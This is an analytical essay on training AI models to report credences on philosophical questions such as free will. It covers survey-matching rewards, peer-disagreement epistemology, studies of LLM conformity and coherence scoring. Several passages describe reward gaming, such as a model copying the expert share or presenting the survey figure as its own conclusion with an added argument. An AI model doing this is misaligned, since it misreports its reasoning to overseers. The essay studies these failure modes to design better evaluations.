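The survey score favours the copyist by the same amount whether or not the view is true. This is sometimes fair to the reasoner. Suppose ten views each have 30 percent support, and three of them are true. A reasoner who reports 0.8 for all ten has an average loss of 0.46 against the truth, while a copyist who reports 0.3 for each has an average loss of 0.21.

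The complaint is much stronger when the reasoner can tell which views are true. If the reasoner reports 0.8 for the three true views and 0.2 for the seven false ones, their average loss is 0.04 against the truth but 0.08 against the survey, where the copyist's is zero. Most of the survey penalty comes from giving different credences to equally popular views, even though those differences are what make the reasoner's opinion useful.

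### Does training favour copying?

The premise about the best report follows from arithmetic, and the premise about copying is clearly true of a published survey. But a philosopher can also arrive at the expert share by reasoning. They might study the arguments for a year, decide that their own judgment is no better than their colleagues', and report 0.3. They get the same score as someone who copied the survey, so the year of study neither raises nor lowers their score.

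In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. If one answer reasons its way to 0.8 and another copies 0.3 from the expert survey, training makes the copy more likely. If both answers copy the survey, their scores are equal and training changes nothing. An answer that discusses the arguments at length and then settles on 0.3 because of the survey scores the same as a bare copy.

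Training against expert shares therefore teaches a model to report the expert share as its credence, with or without reasoning first. Whether the model stops reasoning depends on what else the developers reward. Models also learn from mathematics and programming problems, where reasoning usually helps, and some of that habit may carry over. The argument's conclusion is too strong, but it is still true that the reward gives a model no reason to think about free will and, if the model does think about it, encourages it to report the expert share whatever it concludes.

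### When it is reasonable to agree with the experts

The best defence of the reward is that a reasonable person would often move toward expert opinion anyway. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither should remain confident, even the one who got it right.

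Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the *equal weight view*, according to which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you thought was as likely as you to be right, before you learned that you disagreed. Elga argues that always favouring your own side would have an absurd consequence. After enough disagreements, you would conclude that your peer had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, without having checked any answers.

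The blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* comes close to this reasoning. In the 2020 survey, 73 percent of decision theorists favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, compared with 39 percent of all philosophers. The blogger, who favours one box, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and rates other fields as better because a smaller share of their members favour two boxes. Decision theorists know the arguments for one-boxing, which the blogger would presumably cite to justify this, and most of them aren't convinced.

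*Conciliationism* is the view that disagreement with people you have reason to trust should make you less confident. As Barnett explains in *Philosophy Without Belief*, several philosophers have concluded from it that we shouldn't believe our controversial philosophical views. Christensen argues that the people who agree with him on one question are often his opponents on another, so he can't plausibly think that he belongs to an unusually smart or honest group. If three theories of ethics are equally popular among experts, some versions of conciliationism require a credence of about 1/3 in each, which matches the share of experts who hold it. On those versions, the copyist has the right credence, even if they reached it with little effort, and the reasoner who stays at 0.8 is overconfident.

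Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects to giving peers equal weight and argues that a reasonable credence depends on all the evidence, including the evidence the peers started with. Suppose the arguments for some view support a credence of 0.3, but two people misread them and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they will both say 0.8, but learning each other's credences doesn't seem to make 0.8 reasonable. If Kelly is right, a scorer would need to know who had judged the arguments correctly before deciding how far anyone should move.

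Conciliationism also implies that its own supporters shouldn't be very confident in it, because respected epistemologists reject it. A scorer who relies on it to justify the reward shouldn't be very confident in it either.

Elga denies that his equal weight view requires us to suspend judgment on everything controversial. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably disagree about many related moral questions, so each may never have regarded the other as a peer on the subject. The same could be true of philosophers who disagree about God. If so, the view doesn't require them to adopt a credence midway between their own.

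Even someone who accepts the equal weight view has no general reason to report the share of philosophers who accept a claim as their credence in it, because that share doesn't show how confident the philosophers are. Averaging the philosophers' credences would also ignore whatever the person has worked out alone. A person's *own-reasoning credence* is the one they reach from the arguments, before allowing for what others believe. Their *all-things-considered credence* also takes other people's opinions into account.

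Suppose a reporter's own-reasoning credence is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the survey alone would justify 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. If they started from even odds and their reasoning is independent of the philosophers', they should multiply the two odds. This gives 12 to 7, an all-things-considered credence of 0.63. If they have only repeated arguments that the philosophers already considered, they should stay closer to 0.3. In both cases, the survey score is highest for a report of 0.3 and is 0.11 lower for a report of 0.63.

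### What deference costs a group

A score against the truth would reward deference too, but it would still reward independent work. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a later paper by Barnett, gives an example. Five players on a logic team each work on the same problem, which has two possible answers, and the team submits the majority's choice. Violet is right 90 percent of the time, Ash and the other three are each right 75 percent of the time, and everyone's errors are independent.

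Suppose Ash has seen Violet's answer and has to state a credence. Her expected Brier loss against the correct answer is 0.19 if she relies only on her own work, 0.09 if she relies only on Violet's, and 0.08 if she combines the two. Combining the answers helps slightly because Ash can be more confident when the two agree and less confident when they don't. If she were scored against Violet's answer instead, she could get a perfect score by copying it and would have no reason to try the problem.

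The team has more at stake than Ash does. It is right 93 percent of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, but only 90 percent of the time if everyone copies Violet. With these figures, one player copying her does no harm, but if two do, her answer always wins and the other two players' votes have no effect. The 93 percent figure assumes that the players' errors are independent. If Violet is wrong only on problems that are also too hard for the others, copying her is the better policy.

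Experiments have found some evidence of the same effect. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported that when students in Zurich saw each other's estimates of facts such as Switzerland's population density, their estimates became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. But in 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found that group estimates improved when each person saw the answers of only a few others and nobody had special influence.

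Deference could do more damage to a survey, because one survey can influence the next. Suppose 59 percent of philosophers favour compatibilism. A powerful new objection appears, and only 40 percent of those who think about it independently still favour the view. If half the profession thinks independently and the other half adopts the majority view from the last survey, the new survey will show

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70.

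Support for compatibilism has risen 11 points because of the deferential half, although most people who considered the objection now reject the view. A model trained on the new figure would assign compatibilism a higher credence. Philosophers who then consulted the model would be getting their own earlier opinion back.

Groups also benefit when people work on different ideas. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue a theory that all of them consider less likely. In a simple version of his argument, ten researchers agree that one approach has a 70 percent chance of being right and its rival a 30 percent chance. Each person who works on the right approach has a 40 percent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

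| People on the likelier approach | People on its rival | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.93 |

The community should put four of its ten researchers on a rival approach that everyone thinks is probably wrong. Incentives can bring it close to this. In 2003 Michael Strevens argued that giving scientific credit only to whoever makes a discovery first helps spread researchers across projects. If each researcher wants the best chance of getting the credit, two will choose the rival approach because it is less crowded.

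Kevin Zollman's models, published in 2007 and 2010, show how a community can abandon a good idea too early. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, observe how well their choice works, and share the results. Communities that share less are slower to agree, but in many of his simulations they are more likely to settle on the better method. His example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which was largely correct. Most researchers dropped it for almost thirty years after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that limiting communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, mainly when the problem is hard and the evidence is noisy. If the model fits philosophy at all, philosophy seems likely to fall in that range.

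None of this requires people to have different all-things-considered credences. In the example, all ten researchers give the rival approach a credence of 0.3, including the four who work on it. A reward for reporting 0.3 is harmful if people or models then work only on what they consider most likely.

### Defending views without believing them

Barnett separates these decisions with the example of a doctor called Holly. There are two drugs for an illness, and 45 of the 50 doctors who study it think drug X is better. Holly is one of the five who favour drug Y. In past disagreements of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients drug X, but it may still make sense for her to research drug Y.

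Several philosophers have suggested that philosophers should be able to advance views they don't believe. Sanford Goldberg proposes that they can "speculate" that a view is true, meaning they think it more likely than not but don't think the evidence justifies belief. Requiring a view to be more likely than not is too demanding when there are three or more rivals, since even the most likely one may have a credence below one half. Will Fleisher describes a weaker attitude, *endorsement*, which means committing to a view for research purposes without believing it. In 2019 Alexandra Plakias defended publishing arguments for conclusions that the author doesn't believe.

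Barnett proposes that philosophers should hold the views that seem right to them when they set aside what other philosophers think. In one of his examples, Pat is a physicalist who still finds the arguments for physicalism convincing after most of the profession has become dualist. She might now bet on dualism, but it would be strange for her to become a dualist just because the view is popular. Barnett thinks she can go on defending physicalism sincerely, because it still seems right to her and she has something to say for it. An advocate who had picked the view at random might lack that motivation.

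If philosophers defer to one another, it is unclear what the PhilPapers survey measures. The narrator of *Six Roles for Inclination* is inclined toward taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but would probably bet that two-boxing is correct, since so many good decision theorists favour it. Someone like this could honestly give either answer. Surveying the views philosophers reach by their own reasoning would collect more independent judgments, and so better evidence, than surveying their all-things-considered views, which would partly count the same opinions twice. PhilPapers respondents report what they accept or lean toward, so the results may mix the two kinds of view.

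Applied to language models, the proposal means that a model could report a low credence in a minority view, such as 0.3, and still make the best possible case for it. The survey score rewards only the reported credence, so developers who want the defence would have to reward it separately.

### How models respond to a majority

Language models already defer to stated opinions without being trained to match surveys. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how other people or models had answered. These answers were right half the time, so they carried no information. When nine "experts" all gave the wrong answer to a moral question, the models agreed with them 64 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent when the same answer came from nine "other LLMs".

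The models got between 13 and 38 percent of the moral questions wrong without any prompting, so some of this agreement isn't conformity. But that can't explain the 25-point difference between the expert and LLM labels. On questions about a short passage of text, where the models were more accurate without prompting, the agreement rates were 37 percent for experts and 16 percent for LLMs.

Models don't defer to experts in every experiment. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models such as GPT-3.5 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to bet on the algorithm when they had to choose. A model's trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to which source it will follow.

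Language models conform less when they reason before answering. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models seven identical wrong answers to questions that had a single correct answer. The models gave up their original answer for the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time, but only 6.7 percent of the time if they reasoned first. When they answered without reasoning, meaningless group labels also affected how often they switched. A model assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time if the others were also blue, but only 4.2 percent of the time if they were green. The green majority's answers were just as wrong, so the lower figure doesn't mean the models were checking them more carefully.

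Those questions had clear answers, while philosophical questions usually leave several answers open. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) suggests that this makes conformity more likely. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times each. They then offered each model a choice that included its favourite word and a second word, and said that other participants had all chosen the second.

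| The other participants' word | Average increase in choosing it, with ten participants |
|---|---|
| One the model often chose by itself | 49 points |
| One it never chose, with a similar meaning | 30 points |
| One it never chose, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| One it never chose, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

Even a single participant moved the models by 22 points toward a word they already favored. Following others isn't a mistake here, since several words fit each sentence. If the pattern holds for philosophy, an alleged consensus should have little effect on whether a model believes in other minds, but a large effect on questions such as free will, where it finds more than one answer plausible. A scorer most needs an independent opinion on questions of this second kind.

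One dissenter may not be enough to protect that independence. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines followed a wrong majority about a third of the time, but rarely did so if one other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference to models. If the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. Larger splits can help. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), the conformity rate of Llama 3 70B fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent when the majority shrank from six agents to three.

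### Narrower opinions after training

Training can also reduce the range of opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early models with the American public on 1,498 survey questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with political moderates, OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, scored 0.79, and its text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, scored 0.71. The latter tended to give the dominant view of certain groups with near-certainty, including an approval rating of over 99 percent for Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to treat their measure as "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", because matching public opinion isn't always desirable.

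In the closest test in philosophy, Shi and Haupt trained a small Llama model on philosophers' survey answers. The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their variety, fell by 8.6 percent. Models' disagreements also follow fewer patterns than philosophers' do. The six main patterns accounted for 22 percent of the variation in the philosophers' answers and between 28 and 34 percent in the models'.

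Less variety is not a fault in itself. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that training should make answers more accurate and less toxic, which rules some answers out. The danger is that people who rely on a few models will stop encountering views outside a narrow range. That would be a particular loss in philosophy, where we can't tell which of the missing views are false.

However, not all of these results count against using expert shares as a target. When *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five models from different companies the questions, all five chose compatibilism. Four also said that laws of nature merely summarize regularities, a view that most philosophers who take a side reject. A reward for matching expert shares would make each of these models less dogmatic. But all five would report the same numbers, so we would learn nothing new by asking a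 second model.

Using different models may preserve some disagreement if nobody trains them toward a common target. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents generating ideas together produced a narrower range of ideas when some agents had more authority than others. Mixing three companies' models increased diversity by 34 percent in one such group structure and 15 percent in another, but didn't increase it in groups of equals, which were already diverse.

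### Asking for two credences

One remedy is to ask reporters for two credences, one based only on their own reasoning and one all things considered. The reporter in the earlier example would state 0.8 and 0.63, so they could defer to the experts without hiding their disagreement.

This would also help anyone combining several opinions. In another example from *Six Roles for Inclination*, Ash and Violet are equally good doctors who reach opposite diagnoses. After they talk, Ash becomes undecided and Violet doesn't change her mind. A patient who hears only their final opinions will lean toward Violet's diagnosis, having counted her judgment twice. If the patient hears what each doctor concluded alone, the two opinions cancel out.

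The own-reasoning credence is hard to reward. Scoring it against the survey would encourage copying again. Rewarding its distance from the survey would encourage people to be contrary, and someone who reported 1 for every unpopular view would score extremely well. The Bayesian truth serum could in principle reward people for reporting honestly, but not for reasoning well. Leaving the credence unscored would remove any incentive to distort it, but also any incentive to think hard about it.

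A model that knows the survey can easily game a reward for the own-reasoning credence by presenting the survey figure as its own conclusion, or by adjusting the figure slightly and adding a plausible argument. Even a model that tries to set aside other people's opinions, as instructed, may fail. Barnett compares the task to that of jurors told by a judge to ignore a video. But a juror at least knows which evidence to ignore, while a model learned which arguments philosophers respect and which arguments are good from the same texts.

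Developers can partly check whether the credence a model reports from its own reasoning is based on the arguments alone. They could tell the model in some conversations that 30 percent of philosophers favour a view, and in others that 70 percent do. If the credence changes, it depends partly on expert opinion. But a model could pass this test by ignoring the number in the prompt and still rely on survey results it learned in training.

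### Hiding the survey

A scorer can collect credences from human reporters before publishing any results. This is harder with a model whose training data probably included the 2020 survey. Leaving the figures out of the prompt prevents the kind of influence that Bajaj and Tiganj measured, but doesn't remove anything the model learned about them in training.

A developer could commission a survey on new questions and keep the results secret, but a model could still forecast them. An error of 9 points, like GPT-3.5's when it predicted philosophers' ratings, brings a Brier penalty of only 0.008, while the independent reasoner who answers 0.8 when the expert share is 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.25. So a model that has learned the old survey's results, and how philosophers tend to think, can also get around this remedy. Secrecy would work better on questions unlike anything philosophers have discussed,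 because a model would have less to base its forecast on. It might then need to consider the arguments to predict which ones philosophers would find convincing.

### Grading competence instead of agreement

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason rather than on whether they reach the grader's preferred conclusion. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as most of us can with chess or novels.

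Agreement is hard to keep out of the grades completely. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, is evidence of bad reasoning. Graders could easily treat a conclusion they merely dislike the same way. Suppose they mark essays out of ten and unintentionally add a point when they agree with the conclusion. With graders drawn from the whole profession, an essay for compatibilism would gain an average of 0.59 points, and an essay for libertarianism 0.19. A model can use the survey results to gain an average of 0.4 points by always defending compatibilism instead of libertarianism.

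Assigning the side at random would remove this advantage. The model would have to defend libertarianism half the time, and knowing that it is unpopular wouldn't improve the essay much. The model could still use what it knows about philosophers to anticipate their objections, but that is part of arguing well. Of these remedies, grading essays on assigned sides is the one where knowing the survey results would help a model least, provided experts can rate arguments reliably.

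But the grades would not measure the quality of a credence. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian might be no better or worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. A model could write excellent essays on both sides of the free will debate, earn full marks for each, and then report a credence of 0.59 in compatibilism because that was the number in the survey.

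## Scoring the coherence of credences

A scorer can detect some mistakes in a set of credences without an answer key, a survey or a second reporter. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 to compatibilism, 0.3 to libertarianism and 0.3 to the view that we have no free will. If exactly one of these views is true, the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2, so at least one of them has to change. The scorer could therefore penalize *incoherence*, meaning any departure from the laws of probability, even on questions that never resolve.

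### Why incoherence is a mistake

The older argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. It treats each credence as the price at which the model will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the view is true. The model pays $0.60, $0.30 and $0.30 for the three tickets, a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the model loses $0.20 whichever view is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that a set of credences is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

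*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using the largest guaranteed profit as a penalty, with the tickets' total face value limited to $1. In this example, trading a third of each ticket gives a profit of 6.7 cents. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) gives a short proof of the known result that this profit always equals the smallest change that would make the credences coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one credence moves. Subtracting 0.067 from each of the three credences brings their total down to 1.

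Bets are an awkward basis for judging opinions about free will, because nobody will ever pay out on them and a cautious reporter could refuse to make them. The other argument for coherence uses accuracy instead of money. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total Brier loss in every possible case, and no set beats a coherent one in this way. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a theorem of this kind to argue that incoherent people are failing at accuracy, not just risking money. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues extended the result to all continuous, strictly proper scores that are calculated by adding up a score for each claim.

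These are the losses in the example, before and after taking 0.067 from each credence:

| The true view | Loss with 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | Loss with 0.533, 0.233, 0.233 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 0.340 | 0.327 |
| Libertarianism | 0.940 | 0.927 |
| No free will | 0.940 | 0.927 |

The proof is geometric. Let q be the point whose coordinates are the credences, and let w be a possible case, with a 1 for each true claim and a 0 for each false one. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from q to w. The coherent sets of credences are the weighted averages of the possible cases, which in this example form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let c be the coherent point nearest to q. Then

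|q − w|² = |q − c|² + |c − w|² + 2(q − c)·(c − w).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, some point between c and w would be closer to q than c is. But every point between c and w is coherent, so c wouldn't be the nearest coherent point. Replacing q with c therefore reduces the squared distance to w by at least |q − c|² in every case. Here the last term is zero and the reduction is 3 × 0.067², or about 0.013.

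The other half of the theorem is that no rival set of credences has a lower loss than coherent credences in every possible case. If one did, someone with the coherent credences would have to expect it to score better than their own. But the Brier score is strictly proper, so they expect their own credences to score best.

The saving of 0.013 is tiny compared with the gap of 0.6 between the losses when compatibilism is true and when it is false. The saving also depends on how the model restores coherence. If the model keeps 0.6 for compatibilism and cuts the other two credences to 0.2 each, the total is again 1, but if libertarianism is true, the loss rises from 0.94 to 1.04.

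### Whether exactly one of the three views is true

All of this assumed that the three views are exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one is true. But compatibilism could be true even if we don't have free will. Someone might think that determinism is no threat to free will, but that we lack it anyway because unconscious processes control our choices. If they are right, compatibilism and "no free will" are both true.

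The original credences could then be perfectly coherent:

| | We have free will | We don't |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with determinism | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Incompatible with determinism | 0.3 (libertarianism) | 0.1 |

The top row adds up to 0.6, the right-hand column to 0.3, and the four cells to 1, so a scorer would be wrong to penalize this reporter. The supposed correction could also make the credences less accurate. If free will is compatible with determinism but we don't have it, taking 0.067 from each credence raises the total loss from 0.74 to 0.86.

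The three views cover all four cells, so they are exhaustive as long as both underlying questions have answers. If "free will" is as ambiguous as "going around the squirrel", perhaps none of the views is true. If the three views are exclusive, a reporter who gives 0.2 to none of them being true should have credences in them that add to 0.8. A scorer who required a total of 1 would penalize the reporter for this.

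The PhilPapers question seems to use "compatibilism" for the top left cell only, which would make the options exclusive. But a model might interpret the word more broadly and then be penalized for reading the question differently. It is safer to ask about the four cells directly, with a fifth option for the question being badly posed.

### Turning coherence into a reward

Andrews recommends starting with a list of mutually exclusive possibilities and then defining each claim as a group of them. For example, "We have free will" is the group in the left-hand column of the table. These definitions determine every logical relation between the claims in advance. The model then gives a credence in each claim, and the scorer calculates the penalty. No step requires a correct answer or a human grader.

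The scorer should ask for each credence in a separate run, because a model that can see it has already said 0.6 and 0.3 can subtract them from 1 to get the last credence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares the two ways of asking and treats coherence within a single chat as the weaker requirement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends requiring coherence across runs against the objection that separate runs are like separate people, who are allowed to disagree. It replies that the questions still concern the same world, and that someone can place the bets of a Dutch book in as many separate conversations as they like. Andrews makes an exception for roles, since a model asked to play two different characters has no reason to give both the same opinions.

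Random variation can also look like incoherence. Suppose a model's answers to two wordings of a question both average 0.6, with a variance of 0.01 from run to run. The squared difference between one answer to each wording will still average 0.02. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld corrects for this by sampling each wording 20 to 40 times and subtracting the difference that chance alone would produce.

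Checking a large set of claims completely is impractical. A hundred unrelated yes-or-no claims have 2^100 (about 10^30) possible combinations of answers, so scorers check small groups such as a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy points out that the accuracy proof still works for partial checks. Moving to the nearest credences that satisfy some of the constraints also lowers the total Brier loss in every possible case.

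The penalty gives only a weak incentive to be honest. A reporter whose credences are coherent incurs no penalty for stating them, but would also incur none for stating any other coherent set. The penalty is therefore proper for such reporters but not strictly proper. A reporter whose credences are incoherent can reduce the penalty by misreporting them.

### How consistent models are on conceptual questions

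*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes ACCoRD, a dataset for testing coherence on philosophical and similar questions. It contains close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by language models and filtered by an automated checker. A typical constraint is that a model's credence in A should be at least as high as another copy's credence in "A and B". Other constraints concern how a model ranks its preferences.

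The researchers checked and approved 567 of the constraints by hand, about 4 percent of the total, and used only those in their index. This check matters because a constraint that looks obvious can be false under a reasonable interpretation, as in the free will example, and a faulty constraint penalizes models for being right.

ACCoRD makes up 20 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20 percent comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, and the other 60 percent from LMCA, which compares models' ratings of arguments with experts' ratings. As of August 10, 2026, the highest score on the index was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the expert ratings are noisy. Models already score close to the maximum on the decision theory questions, of which Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent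 correctly. On ACCoRD, even the best model scored well below the 100 points given for perfect consistency.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Forecasting allows a direct test, because the questions eventually resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked eight models, some with more than one prompting method, for probabilities on logically linked questions. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee, then compared it with the Brier scores after the questions resolved. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

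| Check | Requirement | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
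| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Scores on a general knowledge test predicted accuracy less well than the combined checks did, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check may predict accuracy best because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the other three checks in the table but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

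However, better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two of the checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on the others or more accurate.

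The accuracy theorem guarantees a lower total loss over a group of linked claims, but the forecast for any one claim can still get worse. A correction can even turn a right answer into a wrong one if we score only which side of 0.5 the credence is on. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to one wording of a true claim and 0.40 to another. Averaging them lowers the total Brier loss from 0.563 to 0.551 but leaves both credences at 0.475, on the wrong side of 0.5. Dragonevskiy found a similar effect in a small model. Forcing its answers to agree across paraphrases lowered accuracy from 50.0 to 46.8 percent, although forcing its credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1 raised accuracy from 52.7 to 61.2 percent.

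Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on questions with exact answers. In one type of question, a model reads several news sources' reports of an event, along with the sources' track records, and estimates the probability of the event. In separate runs, it estimates the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of the event if that source is careful and if it isn't. Combining these estimates should give the same probability as the direct estimate. The two were within 2 percentage points of each other on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but much further apart for some other models.

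In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is therefore a useful warning, in philosophy too, but it doesn't show which answer to give up. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly inconsistent, the combined estimate was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Potash could find this out only because the questions had known answers.

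Other evidence is weaker still. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports that models' inconsistencies are not strongly correlated with how well calibrated they are. The experiment closest to philosophy is Oesterheld's, in *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*. He reworded 398 criticisms of philosophical and similar positions and measured whether models rated both versions the same. Across about thirty models, consistency correlated at 0.38 with skill at judging arguments, or 0.19 if he included one extremely inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, was among the most consistent.

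Oesterheld considers it more important to know whether prompts that make a given model more consistent also make it a better judge. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between consistency and skill across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature was 0.24, so consistency accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in skill. For Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Selecting prompts for consistency would therefore improve philosophical skill very little, though training might do more than a random search over prompts.

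### Training models to agree with themselves

Earlier experiments suggest one reason why models contradict themselves in the first place. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained small models on texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs. The models' confidence in a sentence roughly followed the share of authors who accepted it, and their beliefs were sometimes inconsistent as a result. Three philosophers can illustrate how this happens:

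| | Determinism is true | If determinism is true, we have no free will | We have no free will |
|---|---|---|---|
| First philosopher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second philosopher | Yes | No | No |
| Third philosopher | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each philosopher is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The shares who accept each claim (2/3, 2/3 and 1/3) are coherent as credences because they average three consistent opinions. The contradiction appears when we round each share to a yes or no. Betz and Richardson's models were mostly more confident than the shares, which would push the models towards this kind of contradiction.

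To fix this, Betz and Richardson had each model write out what followed from a few of its beliefs, trained it on those texts, and repeated the process. Inconsistency fell substantially and the beliefs stabilized. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) found that the same procedure also made models' credences more coherent. Both experiments used an artificial language that could express only the order of items in a list, which is far simpler than the language needed to argue about free will.

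In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a looser kind of coherence to label real questions without an answer key. Their method searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", with high *mutual predictability*, meaning that the model can easily predict each label from all the others. Labelling everything "true" would make prediction trivial, so the method also penalizes logical contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum. Models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels, in tests that included mathematics and common misconceptions. The method did no better than chance when the researchers chose a concept that nothing pointed the model towards, a preference for poems that mention the sun.

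In mathematics, correct answers presumably predict one another because the model has learned what makes an answer correct. In philosophy, answers also predict one another when they belong to the same worldview, as theism and libertarianism about free will often do. The labels a typical theist would choose could be highly predictable, and so could a typical atheist's. The method might therefore select the labels of whichever worldview the model has learned best.

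Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, directly against Dutch books, rewarding it for correct answers to factual questions and penalizing it for incoherent credences. The typical incoherence between a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003 on claims that weren't in the training data. But two of the four runs failed badly, and the model's answers to simple reasoning questions were no better than guesses. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure, one in which every credence was 0.5 and another in which the credences were extreme and agreed with one another but not with the facts.

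Adding a Brier score on claims with known answers largely solved the problem. Eight of ten new runs were stable, and the model answered 84.8 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 percent without the coherence penalty. A larger model was less stable under the same settings. Philosophical claims have no known answers to score against, so a developer would have to hope that the Brier score on factual claims also prevents empty answers about free will.

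### Coherence without insight

The failures in Dragonevskiy's experiment are two cheap ways to satisfy any coherence score. If we reword the three views on free will so that exactly one is true, we can compare some reporters:

| Reporter | Credences | Incoherence penalty | Loss if compatibilism is true | Loss if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly incoherent | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
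| Certain compatibilist | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Certain libertarian | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Undecided | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

(The penalty is the squared distance to the nearest coherent set.)

Only the first reporter receives a penalty. Both certain reporters get a perfect coherence score, even though at least one of them is completely wrong. A reporter could likewise adopt any complete and consistent theory of the whole of philosophy, give every claim in it a credence of 1, and never receive a penalty.

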